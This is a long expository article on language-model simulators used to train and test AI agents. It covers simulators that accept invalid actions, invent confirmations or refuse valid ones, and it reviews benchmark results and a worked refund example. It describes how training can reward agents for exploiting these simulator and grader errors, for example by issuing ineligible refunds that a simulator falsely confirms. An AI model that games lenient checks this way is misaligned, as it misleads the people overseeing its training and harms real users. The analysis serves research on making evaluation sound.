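# Lenient transitions and hallucinated success in environments simulated by language models

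## What a language-model simulator does and how it can be too lenient

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through a website, running commands in a terminal or calling a shop's order system. Developers train and test agents in environments, the systems that receive these actions and return results. Some developers now replace the real system with a language-model simulator, which papers also call a language world model. The simulator is a language model that reads the agent's action and writes what the environment returns, without a real website, terminal or shop running behind it.

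A language-model simulator may return a better result than the real system would, for example by confirming a booking that the real system would reject. An agent that practises against such replies can learn habits that fail in the real system. Simulators also make the opposite mistake and reject actions that would work in the real system.

### The loop of agent, environment and grader

The agent chooses an action, and the environment carries it out and returns an observation, such as a web page, a list of files or an error message. The agent reads the observation and acts again, until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. A grader, which may be a program or another model, then decides whether the agent completed the task and sets the reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sequence of actions and observations is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the developer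 runs many rollouts and adjusts the agent to make the behaviour in high-reward rollouts more likely.

In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ. The agent takes action aₜ, and the state changes to sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). One such step is called a transition. The agent sees observations rather than the state itself, and it chooses its next action based on hₜ, the history of its observations and actions. Its rule for choosing is the policy, π(aₜ | hₜ). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

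Hidden state, the part of the state that the agent has not seen, matters even in ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent asks a shop's system to cancel an order, and the parcel left the warehouse an hour ago. The agent has not seen the warehouse record, but the record still determines what the real system does.

With a language model in place of the environment, the calculation changes. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, define the simulator as a text generator that predicts the next observation:

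ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here c is a written description of the environment, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, a₁ to aₜ are the agent's actions so far, including the current one, and f is the language model. The hat on ôₜ₊₁ marks it as a prediction. The target is oₜ₊₁, the observation that a real environment returned at the same point. *From Word to World* (2025) also treats world modelling as next-state prediction over many turns.

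The formula does not include the state s. A real order system looks up the parcel, but the simulator has to infer the probable state from only the description and the conversation so far. Its reply can be exact when that text determines the answer. Otherwise, the model fills the gap with something plausible.

In a short rollout from *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the simulator both invents data and updates it consistently. A user asks an agent to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery cart. No cart exists, so when the agent requests it, the simulator makes up five items, including a ribeye at $28.99 and salmon at $24.50. The agent removes these two, and the simulator returns the other three with a correct new subtotal of $58.96 and tax still at about 8.5%. Inventing the cart does no harm here because the exercise only needs some cart to work on.

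Developers give the model different information. Lee and colleagues supply the tool's specification, the earlier calls and replies, a profile of the user and the date. They also supply the agent's task, which a real server never receives and which may bias the replies towards the outcome the task calls for. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models simulate software tools, goes much further by providing the complete current state and the tool's program code. Developers who have no access to the system they are simulating cannot supply either.

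### Why developers simulate

Lee and colleagues point out that to build a real environment, a developer must write the software and fill it with realistic accounts, orders and messages for every new kind of application. Avoiding this work is the main reason Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) built Simia, which they describe in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. Simia trains agents on simulated replies without the real tools. DreamGym, another training system, uses a reasoning model to generate practice experience because real rollouts take a lot of resources.

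Some actions are also hard to undo, such as deleting a file, sending an email, placing an order or publishing a private post by accident (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gecko*). The Gecko simulator is used for rehearsal rather than training. The agent tries a plan in it, and if the plan appears to succeed there, the agent receives it as guidance before acting with the real tools.

The Qwen Team say they built Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator that covers seven kinds of environment, for access and control, not to save money. They want to reach systems where real practice is infeasible because the operations are irreversible, the software is proprietary or no public version exists. Control lets a developer deliberately make the simulator harder than the real environment, for example by instructing it to return only part of a search result so that the agent has to take extra steps to find the rest.

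How faithful a simulator needs to be depends on what the developer uses it for. A 2025 blog post, *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, distinguishes a "digital twin", which trains the policy that will run in the real system, from a "vibe simulator", which only tests whether a training method works at all. A digital twin has to be close to a one-to-one replica, but a rough imitation is enough for testing a method because the developer throws the resulting policy away. Simia, DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld all train policies inside the simulator, so they need to meet the higher standard. However, the motives above often lead developers to simulate systems for which they have little real data to check the simulator against.

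### Four lenient errors

A lenient transition is a simulated step that goes better for the agent than the real step would. The step with the made-up food cart was not lenient, because removing an item from a real cart would have worked just as well. Lenient transitions take four common forms.

The simulator may accept an invalid action. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for household tasks, is one example, although its language model writes the simulator's rules as code instead of writing each reply. A manual inspection found most of the rules accurate, but some let the agent switch on an appliance without plugging it in, open a dishwasher while it is running, or operate an object with both hands full.

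The simulator may invent a confirmation. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the agent tried to schedule a workout and the real program returned an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the simulator, returned "Workout scheduled successfully". It also predicted no change to the stored data, so the confirmation was inconsistent with its own prediction. This is a hallucinated success, meaning a simulated confirmation or completed task with no counterpart in the real environment. Liu and colleagues describe this case as rare, and most of the model's other mismatches on failing calls came from formatting.

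The simulator may skip errors that would sometimes occur in reality even when there is nothing wrong with the action, such as a server timing out, a part not fitting or a shop selling out. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) use records of a real project to simulate two workers who build desk lamps in Cairo under an agent's direction. In an early version, the agent had the workers tape light strips inside card tubes. The lamps worked every time, although the agent had never tested the design. Ahmed and Khalil conclude that a language model "tends to make the world too easy". When they left the workers' mistakes to the model, it produced nine, all late reports or detours of a few minutes. They then drew the mistakes at random instead, at rates close to those in the real project.

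Finally, the simulator or the grader may mark a task complete too soon. In one Gecko task, the agent must create a folder inside an existing one and move a report into it. In its first attempt, the agent creates the folder beside the existing one instead. Gecko's grader, itself a language model, detects this mistake, but in a larger test with real tool outputs it passed one in eight failed attempts as complete. The simulator can cause the same error if it controls when the task stops, as in Simia's customer-service tasks, where it can end the conversation once it judges the task complete.

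Developers sometimes write leniency into the instructions. Zhang and colleagues tell their simulator, Gecko, to make up realistic data when the agent looks for something absent from the recorded state, instead of returning "not found". For actions that create, change or delete something, Gecko must report success unless that contradicts an earlier reply. They do this because Gecko's record of the state is only an estimate, and an item missing from it may well exist in the real system. As a result, an agent searching for a customer who does not exist will probably find one. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models deal with failed tool calls, contains a more ambiguous prompt. It requires an explicit message for any error in the input, but also calls for a reply that reflects the tool's intended function "even if the input parameters are incorrect".

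In the office tasks, by contrast, Li, Inan and colleagues instruct their simulator to first compare each action with a list of permitted ones and fail any that is not on it. This check catches a wrong action name or a missing parameter, but a well-formed request that breaks business rules can still pass.

### Strict errors

A simulator makes a strict error when it refuses or fails an action that would work in reality. *SynthTools* (2025), a framework for generating simulated tools, covers both strict and lenient errors under a single requirement of reliability, which means that incorrect calls must produce suitable errors and correct calls must produce valid responses.

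Liu and colleagues found models that broke the second half of this requirement in several ways. One test submits three wildlife observations, all of which the real program accepts. Of the six models whose answers the paper sets out, four rejected the observations. Three of these called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, reported duplicates within one minute, although the observations were more than eleven days apart. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to close a task because it was supposedly already completed, although the state in its prompt gave the status as "in progress". Liu and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the model's general knowledge of task software, which often blocks a second completion, overrode the state in the prompt. If so, strict and lenient errors can both arise because the model writes what usually happens, which may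 help or hurt the agent depending on the case.

The same simulator can be too harsh in some ways and too lenient in others. In the final version of Memphis, all 44 long car rides ran late, compared with four of six in the real project. The simulated wiring technicians kept all 20 of their promised times, while the real ones missed three of five. Ahmed and Khalil traced this punctuality to a mistake in the facts they had supplied, not to the language model. In one trial, a simulated technician refused three times to commit to more work, although the facts gave him the capacity. A separate model that audited the trial estimated a chance of about 45% that this reduced the number of lamps.

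An overall accuracy figure would hide these differences. A more useful measure of leniency is the false acceptance rate, the share of invalid actions that the simulator accepts. Strictness can be measured by the share of valid actions that it refuses. During training, a strict error withholds reward from good behaviour, while a lenient error rewards bad behaviour. Training may then favour a policy because of the simulator's mistakes, which researchers call model exploitation.

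### Errors in the transition and errors in the grader

A false success can come from a wrong reply by the simulator or a wrong verdict by the grader. In the workout example, the reply was wrong, which is a transition error. If every reply is accurate and the grader still passes an unfinished task, the error is in the grader. Developers need to know which kind of error they have, because improving the simulator will not fix the grader's errors.

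Lenient transitions and hallucinated success are hard to separate when one model both simulates the environment and judges the agent. In Simia, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the environment's replies and later decides whether the agent succeeded, with no real system to consult. Its instructions for the office tasks tell it not to accept success merely because the agent claimed to have finished. But the history it reads also contains its own earlier replies, and the instructions don't cover false confirmations in those. Lee and colleagues use more checks. Ordinary code tests each call for missing or mistyped arguments before it reaches the simulator. A model then judges each finished rollout three times, still relying on simulated replies, and the rollout is kept only if most of the verdicts are positive.

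Zhang and colleagues ran a test that separates the errors of Gecko's grader from those caused by simulated tool outputs. They took GPT-4o's solutions to a set of tool-use tasks and used the benchmark's own evaluation program to establish which had succeeded. The grader then judged each solution twice, once with outputs from the real tools and once with simulated outputs. It correctly identified 96.7% of the successes with real outputs and 91.3% with simulated outputs. It correctly identified 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

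The missed failures therefore occur even when every tool output is genuine, so they are the grader's errors. Simulating the tools did not raise the rate of missed failures, but it did cause the grader to overlook more real successes. On this test, simulation made the results stricter, with no measurable increase in leniency. However, the test compares only verdicts on whole tasks, so it cannot detect a lenient reply that leaves the verdict unchanged.

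### An example: the refund agent

We can trace these errors through training with a simple example. The numbers are invented and don't come from a real shop or simulator.

An online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Half of the requests are eligible under the shop's rules, and the agent should grant them. The rest are ineligible, for instance because the return period has ended, and the agent should decline them or escalate them to a member of staff.

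Policy A looks up the order and checks eligibility before it does anything else. It reaches the right outcome in 80% of tasks in the real shop. In the other 20%, it needlessly escalates eligible requests. The simulator and the grader treat these escalations as the real shop would, so the policy also scores 80% in simulation.

Policy B issues the refund at once, which is right for every eligible request. For every ineligible request, the real payment system rejects the refund and the task fails, so policy B succeeds on 50% of tasks in reality.

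The simulator handles eligible refunds correctly but accepts a fraction q of the ineligible ones, where q is its false acceptance rate. When it wrongly accepts a refund, it writes a confirmation, and the grader counts the task as a success. It refuses the other ineligible refunds, and the grader counts those tasks as failures. Policy B therefore benefits from errors in both the transition and the grader, since a grader that checked the return period itself would fail the task despite the confirmation.

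## Accepted invalid actions and skipped errors: checking calls and tracking hidden state

In the refund example, policy B benefits whenever the simulator accepts an ineligible refund. A real payment system refuses such refunds by following fixed steps. It parses the call, checks the arguments against the tool's specification and looks up the order to see whether the shop's rules allow the refund. If they don't, it returns an error and leaves the records unchanged. If they do, it records the payment, so a second request for the same order fails.

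A language model that replaces the program has to reach the same result at every step without running any code. Ordinary code can catch a malformed call before it reaches the model, but the model must track the current state to apply rules that depend on it. Tracking the state correctly is the hardest part, and a mistake may not show until a later action depends on it.

### Parsing the call and checking its arguments

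A call is malformed when it names a tool that does not exist, omits a required argument or supplies text where a number is required. A program can detect these errors from the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of its arguments and their types. Not every simulator runs this check. According to Zhang and colleagues, StableToolBench, an earlier simulator of web services, writes a response to every call, even those a real server would reject.

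The Gecko simulator checks each call against the schema in code, then uses a language model to check requirements stated only in the tool's description. For instance, a stock-price tool may accept any text as its argument, while its description specifies a ticker symbol. "Apple Inc." passes the type check, so the language model has to catch the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested both checks on single-call questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. GPT-4o wrote a call for each question, and calls that passed the benchmark's own evaluation counted as correct. Human annotators divided the failed calls into syntactic errors, which violate the schema, and semantic errors, which fit the schema but contain an unsuitable value. Gecko detected every syntactic error and accepted every correct call with all three checking models. It detected 71% of the semantic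 errors with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

Gecko's false acceptance rate for semantic errors was therefore between 29% and 37%. This range may overstate its leniency, because the labels depend on the benchmark's reference answers, and a real server would not reject a plausible value just because the user meant a different one. GPT-4o also answers about four in five of these questions correctly, so the percentages are based on the remaining fifth of the calls.

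The checking model is instructed to treat an argument as valid whenever it is unsure, which probably explains much of the pattern. In this test, Gecko's validator made no strict errors but let semantic errors through.

*SynthTools* has the opposite balance. It also checks the schema with code and the remaining constraints with a language model, and it returns an error at the first problem it finds. To test it, its developers sent each tool 8 to 10 calls, and a second language model judged the replies. In a separate check on 698 cases, this judge was right in 97%. The simulator correctly handled 95.9% of the calls with schema errors, 83.6% of the calls that broke a documented constraint (such as a valid range for a value), and 82.5% of the valid calls.

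The simulator made most of its mistakes on valid calls. Of all its mistakes, 58.3% were errors returned for valid calls, 31.5% were replies with the right status but wrong or malformed content, and only 10.0% were successes returned for calls that should have failed. Since 13.8% of all replies in the test were wrong, these false acceptances made up about 1.4% of replies. This is some of the clearest evidence against the assumption that simulators are usually too lenient.

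The developers blame many of the invented errors on tool specifications that don't cover every case, so the simulator has to make up the missing behaviour. They regard the skew towards strictness as an advantage, because their system can retry a call after a false refusal, but a false acceptance would enter the training data unnoticed. They also drop tools that produce too many mistakes, which cut their collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. As a result, the agent gets no practice with the tools that are hardest to simulate.

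SynthTools invents its own tools, so a reply in these tests is correct if it agrees with the written specification. A real server may also enforce undocumented rules. In one comparison with existing programs, the simulator matched them on 151 of 161 calls to 20 tools from the ACEBench benchmark. Most of the mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's login before or after it inspects the arguments.

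### Checking the action against the current state

A well-formed call with sensible arguments can still be impossible when the agent makes it, for example because the parcel has already left. In 2024, Wang, Todd and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict the effects of actions in ByteSized32, a collection of small text games. When an action changed the state of the game in a non-trivial way, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time.

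With EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues test newer models under unusually favourable conditions. They ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in 191 programmed environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service, and recorded the state before and after each tool call. From these records they selected 400 samples across 167 environments. For each sample, the model receives the state sₜ, the tool call aₜ and the program code of the tool, cₜ. It predicts the reply ôₜ and a list of changes to the state, Δ̂ₜ:

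(ôₜ, Δ̂ₜ) = f(sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

The evaluator applies the predicted changes to sₜ and compares the result with the state the real program produced. One metric, Config Match, counts a sample as correct only if the two states are identical. The other, Feedback Match, requires the predicted reply to be identical to the real one.

In 20 of the 400 samples the action fails, so the real program returns an error and changes nothing. All seven models left the state unchanged on all 20. Language models can evidently avoid applying an invalid action when they can read both the current state and the rule that forbids it.

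The perfect score comes from only twenty samples, and a model that really fails on 14% of such actions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting it. Config Match ignores the reply, so it counted Claude Sonnet 4.6's false workout confirmation as correct. Many of the models also predicted no change when an action should have altered five or more values, so part of the perfect score may come from a general tendency to predict too little change.

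Supplying the state and the code does not prevent strict errors either. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and MiniMax-M2.7, like DeepSeek-V3.2, refused to close the unfinished task described earlier. Gemini reported an unmet dependency and MiniMax reported that the task could not be found, though the state in the prompt contained neither obstacle. This remedy is also of limited practical use, since a developer who has the tool's code and its current state can often just run the code.

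### Returning the right error

When the simulator refuses an action, it also has to report what went wrong, because the agent uses the error message to correct its next action. In one SynthTools example, an agent looks up a regulation that does not exist. The simulator replies that the regulation's ID is invalid, but it gives the reply the status PASS and the code 200, which web services use for success. A program that checks only the code will therefore record a success, although an agent that reads the text will notice the problem.

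Six of the seven models reproduced the exact error reply for 80% to 95% of EnvSimBench's 20 failing actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 15%, mostly because it returned the message without the structure around it. The models could read the error messages in the tool's code, an advantage most simulators lack.

Documentation often omits error messages and the rules that trigger them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore provoke errors on real servers to build *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark of agents that use personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. They start with valid calls written by people. A language model then alters these calls to produce wrong types, missing fields, out-of-range values and arguments that contradict each other. They send the altered calls to the live servers and record the replies. A language model uses these records to write a Python program for each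 tool that reproduces the tool's successes and refusals. For example, the program checks that a calendar exists before adding an event to it.

Wang and colleagues report that this predicts replies very accurately for servers whose tools mainly carry out operations. A program also treats identical calls identically, while a language model may accept a call once and refuse it the next time. But if the program lacks a check, it accepts the same kind of invalid action every time. The dishwasher that opens while running in TESS is an example of this systematic leniency. If the model inferred too broad a rule from a few refusals, the program would reject valid calls just as consistently. The method also requires test accounts on the live servers, so it cannot help developers who simulate a system because they have no access to it.

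Checking calls doesn't help with errors that occur on valid actions, such as timeouts. Wang and colleagues filter out calls on which the server fails unexpectedly, because they want their programs to learn specific errors instead of general failures. EnvSimBench's programs always give the same result for the same inputs, so its scores don't cover random outages. Developers who want such errors in training have to add them deliberately, as Ahmed and Khalil did when they drew their lamp builders' mistakes at random.

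### Remembering the consequences

Some actions change the state without leaving a trace in the agent's observations. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt in a terminal, which normally prints nothing after a successful deletion. Many steps later, the agent runs "cat report.txt" to display the file. The correct reply is an error, because the file is gone.

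Suppose an agent deletes a file and later tries to read it. No earlier output shows that the file is gone, so the simulator has to infer this from the deletion command and keep track of it for the rest of the rollout. If it loses track, it may print plausible contents for a file that no longer exists. This is a lenient transition, even though the simulator handled the deletion itself correctly.

EnvSimBench shows how often models get the new state wrong in a single step, before they have to remember anything. The table gives the lowest and highest Config Match among the seven models. Some of the original groups have only four to six samples at a given number of changes, so Liu and colleagues also built an expanded set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

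| Changes made by the real action | Samples in original set | Correct state, original set | Correct state, expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 0–24% |

Accuracy falls steeply but unevenly. Most models do well when an action makes many changes that follow one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, but five unrelated updates are much harder.

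The models in the table answered without extended reasoning. When Liu and colleagues switched reasoning on, the range of Config Match scores for state-changing actions in the original set rose from 10.0–23.0% to 19.0–24.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest gain, from 10% to 19%. Their appendix pools the 20 failing actions with the 80 that succeed without changing the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 each got one of these 100 wrong, so the perfect record on failing actions may not hold with reasoning on.

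Models often reply correctly even when they get the state wrong. Liu and colleagues report that four models (Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the samples with three or more changes on which they got the state wrong. The paper's breakdown by number of changes mostly gives higher figures, and for GLM-5 it implies at least 65%. Either way, the agent usually gets no sign that the simulator's record is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made far fewer of these silent errors, but only because they often got the format of the reply wrong as well.

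Some of the errors are harmless. In samples with three or more changes, between 23% and 28% of the wrong states involve a value that is determined only when the program runs, such as the current time. One sample checks a one-time password and updates five values. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B identified all five and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off.

Other models made mistakes on this password sample that could cause different kinds of errors later. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all, which leaves the password marked as unused. A simulator that carried this state forward might accept the same password again, which would be a lenient error. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and GLM-5 all gave exactly the right reply and marked the password as used, but they did not record the verification. The simulator might later turn away a user who had already passed the check, which would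 be a strict error.

Silent errors alone are therefore a poor measure of leniency. Among wrong states with three or more changes where the real action had created new records, the models left those records out 68% to 79% of the time. If the agent later looks for such a record, the simulator will tend to be too strict. Omitting a deletion or a payment tends to make it too lenient. Liu and colleagues do not count how often each kind of error occurs.

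EnvSimBench supplies the correct state before every action, so its scores do not include errors that build up over a rollout. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview has the best result for a single change, 81% on the expanded set. As a rough estimate, if it kept that accuracy over five such actions, with independent errors and no corrections, the state would be entirely correct about 35% of the time (0.81⁵).

Liu and colleagues also trained a small simulator with 4 billion parameters on records of real transitions. It reached 45.3% Config Match overall, slightly above the 42.3% reached by the best of the seven larger models, but only 2% at five changes. A version trained only on actions that change the state never produced the right reply to an action that failed or changed nothing. It tended to write success messages where the real program returned an error or a brief acknowledgement.

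### Keeping the state outside the conversation

Long and colleagues address the loss of hidden state with Trace2Env, a simulator that keeps an explicit record of the current state. It also has a "worldbook", a reference that a language model compiles in advance from recorded sessions with the real system. The worldbook lists the available actions, the variables that describe the state and the rules the model inferred, each with the recorded steps that support it.

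For every action, the simulator reads the worldbook, the state record and its memory of the session, then proposes a reply and a list of state changes. A gate applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks that they affect only variables that exist and may change, and that they break none of the worldbook's constraints. If the changes pass, the gate commits them to the record, and later actions have to be consistent with it. For example, after an action deletes report.txt, the record can show that the file is missing even though the terminal printed nothing.

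By default, when the gate rejects a proposal, it discards the state changes but still sends the proposed reply. If that reply falsely confirms an action, the agent reads it and the simulator stores it in its memory of the session. A stricter setting records a failure instead. The state record is deliberately incomplete, and Trace2Env treats anything missing from it as unknown, not as absent. This avoids refusing access to a file merely because no one has mentioned it yet, but it also lets the simulator invent files.

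To test Trace2Env over whole tasks, Long and colleagues ran an agent in the simulator and then repeated its actions in the real environment. They used 100 household tasks from the text game ALFWorld, of which the agent completes 93% when it plays the real game. When a language model simulated the game from a prompt alone, the agent completed 97% of the tasks in simulation, but only 3% of its action sequences succeeded in the real game. With Trace2Env, it completed 88% in simulation and 85% on replay. The gain was smaller in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with 40 tasks, where replay success rose from 45% to 60%.

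One ALFWorld rollout shows how an accepted invalid action leads to further errors. The agent has to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It enters "put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1", but the real game does not support this command and returns "Nothing happens." The prompted simulator reports that the box is on the table. The agent picks up the next box, places it the same way and finishes the task in simulation. In the real game it is still holding the first box, so every later step fails too. Trace2Env instead returns "Nothing happens." The agent then checks its inventory, asks for help, finds the "move" command in the list and completes the task.

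The simulator first accepted an unsupported verb, and the state errors followed from that. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object somewhere, so a simulator that always accepted "put" could produce a collapse close to the one from 97% to 3% even with perfect memory. The worldbook may have helped more than the state record because it supplied the right commands and the reply to wrong ones. It could include those replies because the model compiled it from 40 successful games that contained some failed actions.

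Long and colleagues tested the state record separately on 354 terminal steps. Removing it lowered the average quality score from 64.9 to 63.9 out of 100, with a standard error of 0.8 on the difference, so the effect may be zero. However, this is a weak test of memory because the simulator receives the real history before each step. The ALFWorld comparison does require memory, but it adds the worldbook, the state record and the gate together. The evidence therefore supports the combination but doesn't show how much the gate contributes.

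It is also uncertain whether Trace2Env causes more strict errors. The agent completed five fewer ALFWorld tasks in Trace2Env's simulation than in the real game, which could be due to refusals of valid actions or to chance. Trace2Env clearly uses more computation. On the terminal steps, it made five model calls per reply, at about $0.19, compared with one call and about $0.04 for the prompted simulator.

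If a developer can read the real database, the simulator has less to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Gecko on τ²-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. They sent read-only requests, such as looking up an order, to the benchmark's real database and simulated only the actions that change data. GPT-5-mini alone solved 65.3% of the tasks. After rehearsing in Gecko, it solved 67.4% when Gecko simulated everything and 71.8% with real lookups. Real lookups remove both invented orders and invented refusals. They can still mislead the agent after a simulated change, because the real database has not changed. An agent that cancels an order in rehearsal and then looks it up may find it still active.

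### Refusing when no record supports an answer

A simulator sometimes has no basis for accepting or refusing a call. Gecko's instructions favour a successful reply in that situation, while *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns an error. *Firefly* trains agents on tools from 240 real servers without contacting those servers during training. Beforehand, a strong language model explores the real tools, and the system stores every call with its reply. It then derives each practice task from a sequence of calls that worked, so the stored calls include at least one way to solve it.

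During training, the simulator first looks for an identical stored call and, if it finds one, returns the stored reply. If it finds only similar calls, a language model chooses the response. The model returns a stored reply if the two calls mean the same thing, such as when they differ only in the plural of a search term. If the difference is minor, such as a request for another file format, it writes a new reply based on the stored ones. Otherwise, it returns an error. If the store contains no similar calls, the simulator returns an error without using the model.

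Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls during evaluation. The agent received an unaltered real reply in 51.5% of cases, a newly written reply in 13.8% and an error in 34.7%. The rule leaves much less room for hallucinated success, because most of what the agent sees came from a real server. The remaining risk comes from the newly written replies and the model's judgement that two calls mean the same thing.

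This approach could produce many strict errors. More than a third of the calls fail because the store does not support them, whether or not the real server would have answered. Some of these calls were surely wrong, but others may have been valid requests that the exploring model never made. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it acceptable because the stored route is always available.

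Their check cannot show how much harm the rule does. In successful rollouts, 75.8% of the calls exactly matched the stored route, while in failed rollouts 66.8% departed from it in a major way. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator does not leak answers to agents that call the wrong tools, but the same pattern would appear if the simulator had refused valid alternatives that agents found. Sending the refused calls to the real servers would distinguish the two explanations, at least for tools whose answers do not change over time.

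Firefly also avoids the problem of hidden state by excluding every server that keeps state between calls or requires a user's login. This allows a weather service but rules out a shop that processes refunds. A stored reply about one order's refund is poor evidence about another's, and the error rule would reject most new refund requests, including eligible ones. Uncertainty penalties, covered in a later section, are less drastic because they let the simulator answer but reduce the agent's reward where the answer looks like a guess.

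## Invented confirmations and early completion: training data and graders that favour success

A simulator that loses track of the state can be too lenient or too strict. It may show the contents of a deleted file, or reject a user who has already passed a security check. Its errors favour success only if something biases the model towards success when the available text doesn't determine the outcome. That bias can come from training data with few failures, a learned expectation that tasks end well whatever the agent does, or a judging model that gives higher scores to replies that sound successful. If the simulator also grades the agent, the agent can be rewarded directly for false confirmations.

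### Training data with few failures

Developers train simulators on records of real environments, and these records need cleaning. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team collected more than ten million rollouts and filtered out material they considered misleading. Several of their filters remove errors or refusals.

In environments with a graphical interface, such as websites and phone apps, the team drop rollouts disrupted by missing files, HTTP errors or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors). They do this because such failures break the causal link between an action and the state that follows. If a site goes down just as the agent clicks "Buy", the outage appears in the record as a result of the click.

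In the same environments, they remove turns in which the screen did not change. They attribute most of these to slow systems or network delays. A simulator trained on these turns would learn to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did.

Another filter deals with agents that repeatedly produce garbled output, get an error and try again. Deleting these turns outright would break the sequence of states, so the team skip the faulty exchanges and carry the current state over to the next valid turn. For software tools and software engineering, they also discard rollouts in which the agent called a tool not on its list.

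Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they could leave the simulator with too few examples of refused actions. This is an inference, not a finding of the Qwen Team. Graphical interfaces often refuse an action by leaving the screen unchanged. Clicking a greyed-out button does nothing, for example, and comparing the screens before and after cannot distinguish this from a slow connection. Retry cycles contain the errors that agents trigger most often at the start of training, when they are least skilled.

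Suppose that 10 of every 100 real replies are refusals, and that filtering the training data removes half of the refusals and none of the successes. Refusals then make up 5 of the remaining 95 replies, or about 5%. This loss does little harm when the history shows that an action must fail. When the outcome depends on hidden state, such as a warehouse record, the simulator must rely on how often similar actions failed in its training data. It would then refuse about half as often as the real system.

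Other parts of the training work against this effect. The two filters for graphical interfaces do not apply to terminals, which supply 37% of the examples in the final training stage, compared with 28% for graphical interfaces. The team also collected public records that include rare errors from web services, but used them only in the first stage. The later stages rely on rollouts left over from training the company's other models, and developers often select successful runs for such training.

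The simulator also learns to follow instructions about outcomes. One instruction describes a machine with a nearly full disk, where installing a large software package must fail with "No space left on device". Developers can therefore request failures that are rare in the data, but only the ones they think of.

In *MLE-WORLD*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep failed runs in their simulator's training data. The simulator reads a machine-learning program and predicts what it will print, including error messages, the training log and the validation score, which measures performance on data held back from training. An agent uses these predictions to choose between programs without running them all. Ko and colleagues argue that a simulator trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent needs it most. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model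 on 497,056 programs, both successful and failed, that agents had written for 17 tasks.

The prediction format also requires the simulator to label the run as clean or as a specific type of crash before it writes any output. In one comparison, adding separate fields for this label and the validation score raised the share of correct outputs from 59.4% to 62.8%.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the simulator chose the right label for 86.4%, compared with 57.2% for the better of two larger models that had only a prompt. It predicted the printed output correctly for 77.9%, compared with 41.1%. These results show that a small model can learn to predict crashes well, but they don't isolate the benefit of the failed runs, because training on the same 17 tasks also gave the simulator knowledge that the prompted models lacked. The figures also combine crashes mistaken for clean runs with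 clean runs mistaken for crashes. A direct test would be to train two simulators on the same number of runs, one with failures and one without, and compare their false acceptance rates.

### A learned expectation of success

A simulator may also learn to predict the outcome mainly from the situation rather than the action. The most direct measurements of this come from video models that developers use to simulate robots, not from language models. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of such models. Each receives a starting image and an action, given as motor commands or a written instruction, and generates a video of what happens next.

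Yang and colleagues point out that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They suggest that a model trained on such data behaves roughly as follows:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a)

Here v is the video, o is the starting image and a is the action. The first factor is the probability of the video given the starting image alone, and the second adjusts that probability for the action. If the first is much higher for videos that end in success and the second adjusts it too little, the model shows a success even when the action should fail. Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias.

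To measure this bias, they take a successful action sequence and alter it so that it should fail. The six alterations include halving the grip force, opening the hand too early and overshooting the object. The starting image stays the same. A vision-language model then compares seven late frames from the altered video with the matching frames from the normal one. If the object's position or state looks the same in most pairs, the video counts as biased. This evaluator agreed with human labels in 87.8% of 294 clear cases.

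Failure preservation is the share of altered actions that do not count as biased, and ideally it would be 100%. The table compares it with the share of normal tasks that the models completed. Yang and colleagues describe the additional training on recordings from GR-1, a humanoid robot, as dominated by successes.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
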